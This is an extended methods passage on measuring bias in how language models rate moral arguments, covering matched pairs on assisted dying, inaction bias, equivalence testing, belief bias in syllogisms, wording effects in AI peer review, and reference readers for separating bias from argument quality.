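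Templates take little work, since a program can fill hundreds of them, and they put the weak step in the same sentence every time, which makes critiques easier to score. They typically fail when that sentence is more believable with one filling than with the other. In this pair, the claim that two things are "no different in any way that matters" is plainly doubtful when it equates a healthy person with a dying one. The claim takes more thought to dispute when it equates a ventilator with a drug, because it depends on whether letting someone die differs morally from helping them to die.

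### What changes when a moral conclusion is reversed

Factual claims usually have a clear opposite. For example, if fear of dying did not fall, it rose or stayed the same, and the same evidence bears on each possibility. Moral claims are harder to pair because the two sides may need different kinds of justification.

Reversing an argument's conclusion sometimes shifts the burden of proof. One argument for assisted dying is that nobody has shown it to harm anyone but the patient, so it is permissible. The apparent reverse is that nobody has shown it to benefit anyone but the patient, so it is wrong. Only a few words differ, but the second argument is much worse. Many people think an act is permissible until someone gives a reason against it, but hardly anyone thinks an act is wrong unless it benefits a third party, since that standard would make reading a novel wrong.

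Reversing a conclusion can also turn an act into an omission. If one argument concludes that a doctor should give a patient a lethal drug and the other that the doctor should not, a model biased towards inaction would favour the second argument whatever its view of assisted dying.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios that separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who can kill it humanely waits for the driver's word, and the model must say whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether the driver should stop them. Doing nothing leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second. A model that consistently prefers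 one outcome should therefore answer yes to one question and no to the other. If it answers no to both, it has chosen inaction twice, with opposite results.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios, and the models chose inaction in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time. To select hard cases, Lee and colleagues had given a model five personas, each based on an ethical theory such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and kept only scenarios in which at least two personas consistently preferred opposite outcomes. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all 657 they had constructed. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is consistent, since Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but chose to intervene in both versions 23% of the time.

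Inaction is always the answer "no" in this measurement, so a model that tends to say no would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and also had a yes–no bias that people did not. OMIT also measures what a model would choose, which may differ from how it rates an argument for that choice.

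Still, swapping the default is a good precaution. The experimenter can add a second scenario in which a pump will deliver the lethal drug unless the doctor stops it, so that each conclusion recommends an act once and an omission once. Writing the swap into the scenarios is better than asking for it in the prompt, because when Lee and colleagues asked models to imagine the swapped version before answering, the average rate of double inaction went up.

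The two conclusions may also rest on principles of different weight. The argument that assisted dying is wrong because it kills a patient rests on one of the strongest moral prohibitions, and the argument that it is right because it respects the patient's wishes may be weaker, even if the experimenter matches the sentences carefully. The best remedy I know of within the design is to derive both conclusions from one principle and vary the facts. For example, both arguments could start from the principle that a dying patient's choices should be the patient's own. One would add that a legal option lets patients choose when they die, and the other that it exposes them to pressure from relatives. However, much real moral disagreement is about which principle matters more, and a pair like this can't represent that disagreement.

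### The assisted-dying pair, step by step

The experimenter first writes the method, which is word for word the same in both versions. In it, 400 patients answer a questionnaire about fear of dying shortly before the law changes and again six months later.

The two versions then give opposite results. The average score starts at 50 out of 100 in both, then falls to 40 in one and rises to 60 in the other. It starts in the middle of the scale so that it has room to move 10 points in either direction. A score that started at 95 could not rise by 10.

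The last step in each argument is a moral principle, and in the pair as first described, the two principles may not be equally convincing. One is that legalisation is right if it does good by reducing fear, and the other is that it is wrong if it does harm by increasing fear. The difference is easy to miss, but many people believe that a harm counts more against a policy than an equal good counts for it. Also, a policy that does some good unfairly may not be right. An unbiased reader could therefore rate the argument against legalisation higher. If a model favours legalisation, this difference in quality could offset its bias and make it look fair.

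Replacing "right" and "wrong" with a comparison, and using the same principle in both versions, fixes this. Both versions can say that the morally better of two laws on assisted dying is the one under which dying people are less afraid. The permissive law is then better if fear fell after legalisation, and the restrictive law is better if fear rose. A reader can still object that fear isn't all that matters, but that objection applies equally to both versions. The question about the model's prior stance must also change, from whether legalisation is right to which law is morally better.

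The two versions still differ in that one defends the new law and the other defends the old one. The experimenter can control for this by adding a second country that used to permit assisted dying and then banned it.

| Change in the law | Fear of dying afterwards | Law the argument favours |
|---|---|---|
| Legalised | Fell | Permissive |
| Legalised | Rose | Restrictive |
| Banned | Rose | Permissive |
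| Banned | Fell | Restrictive |

Each conclusion now has one argument that cites rising fear and one that cites falling fear. One of the two defends the old law, and the other defends the new one. If a model is biased towards claims of rising fear or towards keeping existing laws, it will rate one argument for each conclusion higher than the other. Averaging the two ratings for each conclusion removes this effect if it is about the same size in both countries.

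### Checking that the arguments match

Even a carefully written pair needs independent ratings. The raters should include people on both sides of the issue, and none of them should know the experiment's purpose or which argument its designers expect to do better. Raters can't judge a whole argument without seeing its conclusion, but they can rate the credibility of a premise first. The experimenter should report the ratings from each side separately so that readers can see any partisan difference.

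Length and reading level are simpler to check. They match almost automatically when two versions differ by only a few words. Arguments with parallel premises need more attention, because one side's point may take longer to explain. Cutting an argument to the right length can remove a step it needs, so the experimenter should collect the ratings after the final edit.

Readers can find it easier to compare two arguments than to score each one. In the Bradley–Terry model, each argument *i* has a quality score *θᵢ*, and the probability that a reader prefers *i* to *j* is e^*θᵢ* / (e^*θᵢ* + e^*θⱼ*). Two arguments with equal scores each win half the time, and a difference of 0.2 gives the better one about 55%. An experimenter could write ten arguments for each side and choose one from each so that their scores are as close as possible. Some readers must compare arguments across sides, because comparisons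 within a side show which of its arguments is best but not whether the best arguments on the two sides are equally good.

Raters may also miss differences that matter. Palomino and colleagues found that readers recruited online noticed extreme differences in one-sidedness between two texts, but noticed subtler ones only with some training or visual help. Those readers were not judging argument quality, but the experimenter can guard against the same problem by including a few pairs with a known difference in quality. If the panel rates those pairs as equal too, its rating of the real pair is little evidence that the two arguments are equally good.

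An equivalence test can show whether the two arguments' average ratings are close enough to treat as equal. Experimenters often call the arguments equal because they found no significant difference, but Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a test with too few raters can miss a real difference. He recommends an equivalence test instead. The experimenter decides in advance on a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference at least that large in favour of the first argument and one to rule it out in favour of the second. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

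Suppose the margin is half a point on a seven-point scale. Sixty readers, 30 from each side, rate both arguments. The average difference is 0.2 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 within each side.

1. The standard error is 1.5 / √60 = 0.19.
2. An ordinary test gives t = 0.2 / 0.19 = 1.03 and p = 0.31, so the difference is not significant.
3. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.52. It extends past the margin, so the experimenter has not shown that the arguments are equivalent.

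With 300 readers and the same averages, the interval would run from 0.06 to 0.34. The difference would now be statistically significant, but the arguments would pass as equivalent because any difference is probably too small to matter.

The same reasoning applies to Edwards and Smith's materials. Their average ratings of the two sides differed by 0.04 points, and the test statistic they report implies a standard error of about 0.15. The 90% interval is therefore roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so the two sides pass with a half-point margin when all seven issues are taken together. Taken individually, the pairs on the death penalty, death sentences for murderers under 16, and blood-alcohol checks could not pass, because their observed differences are already larger than half a point. Edwards and Smith also found that the difference between sides did not vary significantly by issue (F = 1.67), but this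 doesn't show that each pair matched, for the reason Lakens gives. A model experiment that reports results for individual pairs should test each pair separately.

For a matched pair, the margin should be well below the evaluative asymmetry that the experimenter hopes to detect. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where researchers treat a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale as the smallest that matters for back pain, because patients begin to report feeling slightly better at that point. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* uses a much looser standard and accepts test versions whose response times differ by up to 0.6 standard deviations. With the ratings in the worked example, that standard would allow a difference of 0.9 points. If a pair could differ in quality by that much, a model that rates one argument 0.7 points higher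 may only be responding to a real difference in quality.

Replacing the human panel with a model is risky. One of the human studies that Pate and colleagues repeated used the same arguments in every condition and changed only the surrounding information, yet most of the models they analysed varied considerably in how they rated one side's arguments relative to the other's. *ArgBench* also reports weak results on rating argument quality, though not all of them reflect poor judgement. Qwen3-32b, for example, did not finish its reasoning on 76% of the quality questions when it had to reason step by step. Newer models may do better, but a model that shares the evaluator's prior stance could still approve a mismatched pair.

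### When a model writes both sides

Many experimenters will want a model to write the arguments as well. For *Echoes of Agreement*, GPT-4 wrote 62 arguments supporting political propositions and 62 refuting them, and the researchers checked their quality by hand. Using one model for both sides at least keeps the author the same. Pairing human-written arguments with model-written ones would be worse. *Argument Collapse* (2026) reports that two reward models, which score text according to learned human preferences, favoured model-written arguments over human ones in 84% and 78% of debates. After the human arguments were paraphrased, the figures were 78% and 85%, so rewording does not reliably remove the preference.

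A model that writes both arguments may write better for one side than for the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their stance on 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, five times each. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

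Every model debated every other on each question. In the simultaneous format, debates ran for three rounds of about 200 words, and both debaters wrote each round's argument without seeing the other's. Each model argued both positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, reading the arguments in both orders.

Carro and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 100 points higher is expected to win about 64% of the time. GPT-o3 scored 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. All four models had higher ratings when defending their own prior stance. They also won more often with their own stance in a separate format, in which a model answered the judge's questions without an opponent.

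Carro and colleagues then had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's prior stance and one against it, without being told which was which. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the writing model's stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). When asked which argument was less attacking, it chose the one against the stance 46.4% of the time, so it rated those arguments as slightly more combative. There were three comparisons per question for each of four models, or 1,740 in total. With that many, even a small preference can be highly significant, so the p-values give little indication of how large the differences in clarity and evidence were.

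Oddly, the models were more persuasive when defending their own stance but wrote better arguments against it. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one rejects takes more effort, as lying does in people, and produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt how far this applies to models. The persuasion result may have a simpler explanation. Some of the questions have an answer that almost everyone would give, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. If all four models reject the bribe, the debater arguing against its own stance always has to defend bribery, which is harder. The debate judge may also have agreed with the models from the start. It chose the same side in 84.5% of the simultaneous debates on a given question, regardless of who was arguing, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its prior beliefs mattered.

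The quality result is harder to explain this way, because a judge that shared the writers' views would probably prefer the arguments it agreed with. But Carro and colleagues did not measure GPT-5-chat's stance or use human judges, so it isn't clear whether the arguments really were better. The models were also trying to win a debate, and their arguments might be closer in quality if they were asked for two of equal strength.

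If a model writes a better argument for one side than for the other, testing the same model on those arguments will give a distorted measure of its bias. Suppose the model favours legalisation, but its argument against legalisation is half a point better. If it then rates arguments it agrees with half a point too high, it will give the two arguments equal ratings and appear unbiased. If its argument for legalisation were better instead, the experiment would exaggerate the bias. Writing more pairs with the same model doesn't help, because the difference in quality would favour the same side each time.

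A better plan is to have two writers with opposite prior stances each write both sides, so that each conclusion has one argument from a writer who accepts it and one from a writer who doesn't. Models often agree on moral questions, so one of the writers may have to be a person. Even then, the same writer should write both arguments in a pair. For study-based pairs, it is simpler to have a person write the shared text and change only the result and the conclusion, which gives the model almost no opportunity to write one side better.

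## Differences in how plausible the arguments look

Two arguments with the same structure can still differ in *surface plausibility*, which is how believable an argument looks from its wording and content, regardless of whether its reasoning holds. In the assisted-dying pair, a model may find the claim that the permissive law is better more believable than the claim that the restrictive law is better, and a 10-point fall in fear of dying more believable than a 10-point rise. It may also be more convinced by a text that states its findings firmly than by one full of "perhaps" and "might".

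The experimenter deliberately varies the believability of the conclusion to see whether it changes how the model rates the reasoning. The believability of the premises and the polish and confidence of the wording are confounds. If either differs between the two arguments, it can create a gap in ratings that looks like bias, or hide a real bias. The premises are harder to control than the wording, because in a valid argument their believability is partly tied to that of the conclusion.

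### One syllogism in four versions

Syllogisms show the problem most clearly. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories. A reader with belief bias judges its validity by whether the conclusion is believable.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All roses are flowers. All flowers are plants. So all roses are plants. | All roses are flowers. All flowers are animals. So all roses are animals. |
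| Invalid | All roses are plants. All flowers are plants. So all roses are flowers. | All roses are plants. All trees are plants. So all roses are trees. |

Both valid arguments put one category inside a second and the second inside a third, so the first must be inside the third. Both invalid arguments put two categories inside a third, so those two may not overlap. A reader who judges by logic accepts the arguments in the top row, while one who judges by belief accepts those in the left column. They disagree only about the valid argument that roses are animals and the invalid argument that roses are flowers, so an experiment that omits both can't distinguish the two readers.

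Three of the four arguments have only true premises. The valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion has a false premise, that all flowers are animals. Rewriting the argument can't fix this, because a valid argument with only true premises must have a true conclusion. A model that wrongly calls this argument invalid may therefore be reacting to the false premise rather than the conclusion.

The same holds for degrees of belief. Suppose a reader is 10% sure of the conclusion of a valid argument with two premises. The conclusion is true whenever both premises are, so the reader can be at most 10% sure that both are true. The premises' probabilities can then add up to at most 110%, so at least one must be 55% or lower. If the reader is instead 90% sure of the conclusion, both premises can be as high as 95%. An experimenter can still make the premises of two such arguments equally credible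 to the reader, but only by making the congenial argument's premises doubtful too.

This limit doesn't apply to arguments that aren't valid. A reader can accept a study's finding that fear of dying rose among 400 patients and still reject the conclusion that the restrictive law is better. This is one advantage of building pairs from studies.

### Early experiments on models

Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgement a *content effect*, and belief bias is one example. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models the same newly written problems. They cite a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Participants also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions,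 but this effect was weaker.

A later version of the paper covers Chinchilla, several versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5, which are all old models now. Every model, like the people tested, judged syllogisms more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people and most of the models relied more on the logic.

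Lampinen and colleagues found that content had no significant effect on accuracy in an easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models rarely got these wrong, so content could make little difference to accuracy. A matched-pair experiment could miss a bias for the same reason if the flaws in its arguments are very obvious.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. It tested them on syllogisms about familiar objects and about invented ones, as in "All zint are thade". Before tuning, GPT-3 rejected invalid arguments only 4 percentage points more often when the conclusion was unbelievable than when the words were nonsense. For two tuned versions, the differences were 55 and 65 points. Tuning may have introduced the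 bias, but the untuned model would also show almost no difference if it could hardly do the task.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for a cause inside the models. They built 1,280 syllogisms from all 64 combinations of premises, half with true conclusions ("Some dogs are canines") and half with false ones ("Some dogs are cats"). Ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged whether each syllogism was valid, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows the percentage of arguments that each of two models called valid, calculated from the published accuracies.

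| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 32.5 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Their measure of the content effect is how much more often a model says "valid" when the conclusion is believable, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the gaps were 39.1 and 30.5 points, which average to 0.348 on a scale where 1 means that the model's answer depends only on whether the conclusion is believable. Qwen3-14B scored 0.213. With step-by-step reasoning, the two scores fell to about 0.1 and below 0.02.

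Most of Qwen3-14B's effect comes from rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, the only condition where a premise has to be false. Perhaps the model was mostly objecting to false premises, but the accuracies alone can't show whether it was.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text:

1. They averaged the activations for arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a "validity" direction.
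2. They asked the model whether the conclusions alone were true, and computed a "plausibility" direction in the same way.
3. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was between about 0.5 and 0.64. For two unrelated concepts used as controls, similarity with validity stayed between −0.17 and 0.13.
4. They added the plausibility direction to the activations while the model was judging validity, or subtracted it. In some of the later layers, this reversed most of the model's answers.

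Among 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. The last step is better evidence than this correlation because it involved changing the activations and measuring the effect on the judgements.

Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the content effect by adding a direction that separates the task of judging validity from the task of judging truth. The effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, with no loss of accuracy. These figures are for the layer that worked best in each model, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

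Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect without making the two directions significantly less similar. The models may have learned to work around the confusion when they write out their reasoning, even though it remains in their activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. If so, models have seen few valid arguments for implausible conclusions, which they have to judge in a matched-pair experiment on validity.

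### Reasoning models in 2026

One of the 2026 tasks in SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, was about content effects. Teams built systems to judge syllogisms in English and eleven other languages, and in some versions the systems had to ignore irrelevant premises. SemEval's measure of the content effect isn't comparable with Bertolazzi and colleagues', because it also counts a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid". For example, a model that is right about 95% of valid arguments and 85% of invalid ones, whatever their conclusions, scores 5 points on SemEval's measure and 0 on theirs.

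The best systems made almost no errors. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash alone judged 98.43% of the English syllogisms correctly, with a content effect of 2.13 points. When the model only rewrote each argument in the form "All A are B" and a fixed program checked its validity, accuracy was 100% and the content effect was 0.

A score of 2.13 is roughly what an unbiased model would get by chance. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková et al., 2026) showed that a model with the same accuracy *a* in all four cells has an expected content effect of about 200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)), where *N* is the number of arguments per cell. The English test had 191 arguments, about 48 per cell, so the formula gives 2.3 points at 98% accuracy. The expected effect is above zero because the measure counts the size of each difference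 between cells but not its direction, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Only four submissions to the English task had a content effect significantly different from an unbiased model's.

Content effects haven't disappeared. In an earlier trial by Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored only 92.10% on the raw syllogisms, with a content effect of 10.63. An unbiased model with that accuracy would average a content effect of about 4.4 on a test of the same size. Kartáč and colleagues also asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, to judge validity directly, and it scored 84.17% with a content effect of 14.67.

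*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often had the same belief bias as direct answers, with the written reasoning justifying whichever answer was more believable. The prompt told the models to ignore plausibility, so an instruction like the one Edwards and Smith gave their students is not a reliable remedy. The experiment limited each answer to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and models trained to reason at length may do better.

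Success on syllogisms may also be weak evidence about other biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on six decision biases, including confirmation bias and anchoring. The reasoning models were slightly more biased on average, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable (p = .157), and there were only five test items per bias. The results for syllogisms are probably a best case, because syllogisms, unlike most moral arguments, have a definite answer that a model can work out by a fixed procedure.

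### Confident wording in machine peer review

The best evidence on wording comes from scientific papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways, with instructions to keep the scientific content unchanged.

Two versions imitated native and non-native academic English. They differed in vocabulary range and sophistication, stock phrases, sentence structure, and expressions of certainty, but neither contained grammatical errors. The other two differed in confidence. The confident version had 0.8 hedges ("may", "suggests") and 3.2 boosters ("clearly", "demonstrates") per 1,000 words, and the hedged version had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters.

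Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10, with 4.5 as the acceptance threshold. The table compares the confident and hedged versions, with the confident version first in each cell.

| Reviewer | Mean score | Papers where this version scored higher | Papers where only this version was accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 and 3.5 | 20% and 8% | 5.6% and 1.0% |
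| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 40% and 6% | 21.0% and 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 and 4.5 | 36% and 27% | 15.1% and 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 7.2 and 6.7 | 52% and 9% | 0.2% and 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 and 7.7 | 36% and 10% | 0.2% and 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 and 5.3 | 55% and 19% | 19.6% and 7.9% |

All six models preferred confident wording. How often a decision flipped depended on both the size of this bias and where the scores lay. Gemma3 lowered its scores for hedged papers more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but it still accepted almost every paper.

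Even without bias, a model would sometimes accept only one version of a paper, because its scores vary from run to run. Native and non-native wording made no consistent difference to scores, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the native version of 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%. The 21.0% for confident wording therefore means little unless it is compared with the 2.8% in the other direction.

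Macharla Vasu and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a preference for native wording. When they told the reviewers to put substantial weight on linguistic style, GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. An experimenter who finds no evaluative asymmetry should run a similar check by instructing the model to favour one conclusion.

Confidence affects scores mostly through a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the hedged papers below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident ones significantly above them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores of all three models tested this way, while removing boosters had a smaller effect.

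Part of the penalty may be justified, because a paper that says its method "may" improve accuracy claims less than one that says it does. An automatic measure of factual consistency, with a maximum of 1, gave the hedged versions 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Ignoring the hedges and boosters raised the hedged score only to 0.935. The hedged versions also had about nine times as many hedges as the original papers, so ordinary differences in wording should matter less than the table suggests, though an experimenter looking for an asymmetry of half a point still can't ignore them.

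### Controls and their limits

An experimenter can replace an argument's content with nonsense words, as in "all zint are thade", to test how well a model judges the argument's form when it has no relevant beliefs. This works for syllogisms, but a moral pair is meant to vary whether the conclusion fits a prior stance, and nobody has a prior stance on a nonsense claim.

Replacing only some of the terms with made-up words is more useful. One argument could say that every zint act is wrong, that assisted dying is zint, and that assisted dying is therefore wrong. Its partner would replace "wrong" with "permissible". The conclusions remain opposed, and the model has no background information about zint acts that could favour either side. But a model that treats assisted dying as certainly permissible can still infer that the first argument has a false premise.

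Models can also favour an answer they have just given, even when the problem uses nonsense words. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models reasoning problems about invented objects and revealed new facts one at a time. Nearly all the models were more accurate when a new fact supported their previous answer than when it undermined that answer. A model that never changed its answers would produce the same gap, so this may be inertia rather than a preference for the earlier answer. Either way, it's another reason to assess each argument in a fresh conversation.

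Rating premises and conclusions separately can show where two arguments differ. However, raters may recognise which side a moral principle supports even when they don't see the conclusion. The model under test is an especially poor choice of rater. If it underrates every premise that supports a conclusion it is biased against, matching on its ratings will select arguments that have unusually good premises for that conclusion, which will hide the bias.

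Rewriting both arguments in one style reduces differences in wording, and counting hedges and boosters afterwards shows whether it worked. But a rewriter can change what an argument claims, as the consistency scores for the hedged papers suggest. If the evidence only weakly supports a conclusion, for example, removing "may" makes the argument overconfident, which is a flaw the experimenter didn't plan.

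A stronger approach is to write a confident and a hedged version of each argument. Suppose a model rates the argument for the permissive law 5.5 in its confident version and 4.9 in its hedged version, and the argument for the restrictive law 4.7 and 4.1. Confidence adds 0.6 points to each argument, and the argument for the permissive law scores 0.8 points higher in either style. An experimenter who compared only the confident argument for the permissive law with the hedged argument for the restrictive law would have found a gap of 1.4 points. With the styles swapped, the gap would have been 0.2.

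Crossing style with conclusion controls only the features of style that the experimenter varies, and it doubles the number of texts. The average is also harder to interpret if style affects ratings more for one conclusion than for the other. A model that gives lower ratings to hedged arguments only when it disfavours their conclusion is showing a separate bias, so the experimenter should report all four ratings.

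Experimenters can also control for the text's probability under a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the average logarithm of these probabilities measures how predictable the text is. Experimenters can then regress the ratings on this average and the argument's conclusion to estimate how much of the gap in ratings remains between equally predictable texts.

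This control does little for closely matched pairs. Suppose two 300-token texts differ only in "fell" and "rose", which have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and all other tokens are equally likely in both. Their average log probabilities per token then differ by ln 3 / 300, or about 0.004, even though that one word reverses the argument. Separately written arguments differ more, but a text can be predictable because it is smoothly written or because its claims are plausible given what the model has learned, and the average combines the two. An average over the conclusion alone would mostly measure whether the conclusion is believable, which the experimenter should not control for.

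### Why adjusting for the conclusion can hide the bias

Adjusting for every difference in plausibility, including that of the conclusions, removes the effect the experiment was designed to measure, because a model's prior stance affects its ratings largely by making one conclusion more believable than the other.

Suppose a model rates the reasoning in congenial arguments 5 out of 7 on average, and the reasoning in equally good uncongenial arguments 4. It rates the believability of the congenial conclusions 6 and of the uncongenial conclusions 2. If each extra point of believability raises the reasoning rating by 0.25, the 4-point difference in believability accounts for 4 × 0.25 = 1 point, which is the whole gap between the reasoning ratings. Adjusting for believability therefore reduces the asymmetry to zero, even though the model rated equally good reasoning differently because of its conclusions.

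Adjusting for the conclusion's believability shows whether the model favours a conclusion by more than its belief in it would explain. That matters to an experimenter looking for a motive, but a model can evaluate arguments asymmetrically without one. The main estimate should therefore adjust only for differences in premises and wording, using ratings from readers who don't share the model's stance.

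## Separating the model's bias from differences between the arguments

Suppose a model that favours the permissive law on assisted dying rates the argument for that law 5.5 out of 7 and the argument for the restrictive law 3.5. The 2-point gap could be an evaluative asymmetry, or the first argument could be better. Equivalence checks can bound the difference in quality but can't prove that the arguments are equally good. Running the model another thousand times wouldn't separate the two explanations, because the model's stance and the two texts would stay the same.

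Edwards and Smith largely avoided this problem by choosing issues on which readers were evenly divided. The better argument in a pair matched the views of only about half the readers, so its advantage mostly cancelled out across the group. This doesn't happen with a single model, because it usually takes one side.

### Two readers and two unknowns

Each reader's gap is their rating of the argument for the permissive law minus their rating of the other argument. Let *q* be the number of rating points by which the argument for the permissive law is better. Let *b*, the evaluative asymmetry, be the number of points by which a reader's stance shifts the gap towards their own side.

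- A reader who favours the permissive law has a gap of *q* + *b*.
- A reader who favours the restrictive law has a gap of *q* − *b*.

Half the sum of the two gaps is *q*, and half the difference is *b*. Suppose the model's gap is 2.0 and an opposed reader's gap is −0.4. Then *q* = (2.0 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.8 and *b* = (2.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.2, so 0.8 points of the model's gap come from the arguments and 1.2 from its stance. The opposed reader is as biased as the model but looks almost impartial, rating the arguments only 0.4 points apart, because that reader's bias works against the better argument.

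The calculation assumes the two readers are equally biased. If they aren't, half the difference is the average of their biases, which may be far from the model's bias. Each row below produces gaps of 2.0 and −0.4.

| True quality difference | Model's bias | Opposed reader's bias | Formula's estimate of the model's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

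The two gaps show only that the biases add up to 2.4. If neither reader is biased against their own side, the model's bias could be anything from 0 to 2.4. A third reader with no stance would make it possible to calculate the model's bias, because that reader's gap is *q*.

The formula also assumes that *q* is the same for both readers. Suppose the argument for the permissive law is longer, and the model gives more credit for length than the opposed reader does. Their gaps will then differ even if neither reader's view of assisted dying affects its ratings, and the formula will count that difference as bias. The same happens if one reader uses the whole rating scale and the other mostly gives ratings near the middle.

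Testing many topics can replace a second reader only if argument quality is unrelated to the model's stance. The better argument would then sometimes be on the model's side and sometimes on the other, and the differences would average out. But a model that has learned anything from the arguments in its training text will tend to hold positions supported by good arguments, so *q* will favour the model's side on average, however many topics are tested.

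### Who can serve as a reference reader

A *reference reader* is a person or model with a neutral or opposed prior stance, whose ratings show how much the two arguments differ in quality. There are five main candidates.

| Reference readers | What the experimenter has to assume |
|---|---|
| Neutral people | They have no bias, and they respond to the same qualities as the model |
| People on both sides | Supporters and opponents are equally biased, and they respond to the same qualities as the model |
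| A model with the opposite stance | The two models are equally biased and have the same tastes |
| The same model with an opposed persona | The persona reverses the bias and changes nothing else |
| The same model, fine-tuned to the opposite stance | The training reverses the bias and changes nothing else |

Neutral people are the obvious choice of raters, but having no strong opinion doesn't make someone neutral enough. When Edwards and Smith looked only at participants with moderate views, prior opinion still correlated with ratings in the biased direction for all 14 arguments. The correlations ranged in size from .10 to .72, though few were statistically significant. If most of the moderates on a panel leaned the same way, their ratings would therefore give a slightly wrong value of *q*.

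People on both sides are easier to recruit. Suppose supporters of the permissive law have an average gap of 1.9 and opponents an average gap of −0.9. The midpoint, 0.5, estimates *q*, so a model with a gap of 2.0 has a bias of 1.5. This estimate assumes that the two groups are equally biased in opposite directions, but the model's bias can differ from theirs. If the supporters' bias is 0.8 points larger than the opponents', the true *q* is 0.1 and the model's bias is 1.9. With a large panel, the experimenter can also plot each person's gap against the strength of their stance and read off the gap at the neutral point. This accounts for one group holding stronger views than the other, but it assumes that the gap changes steadily with stance.

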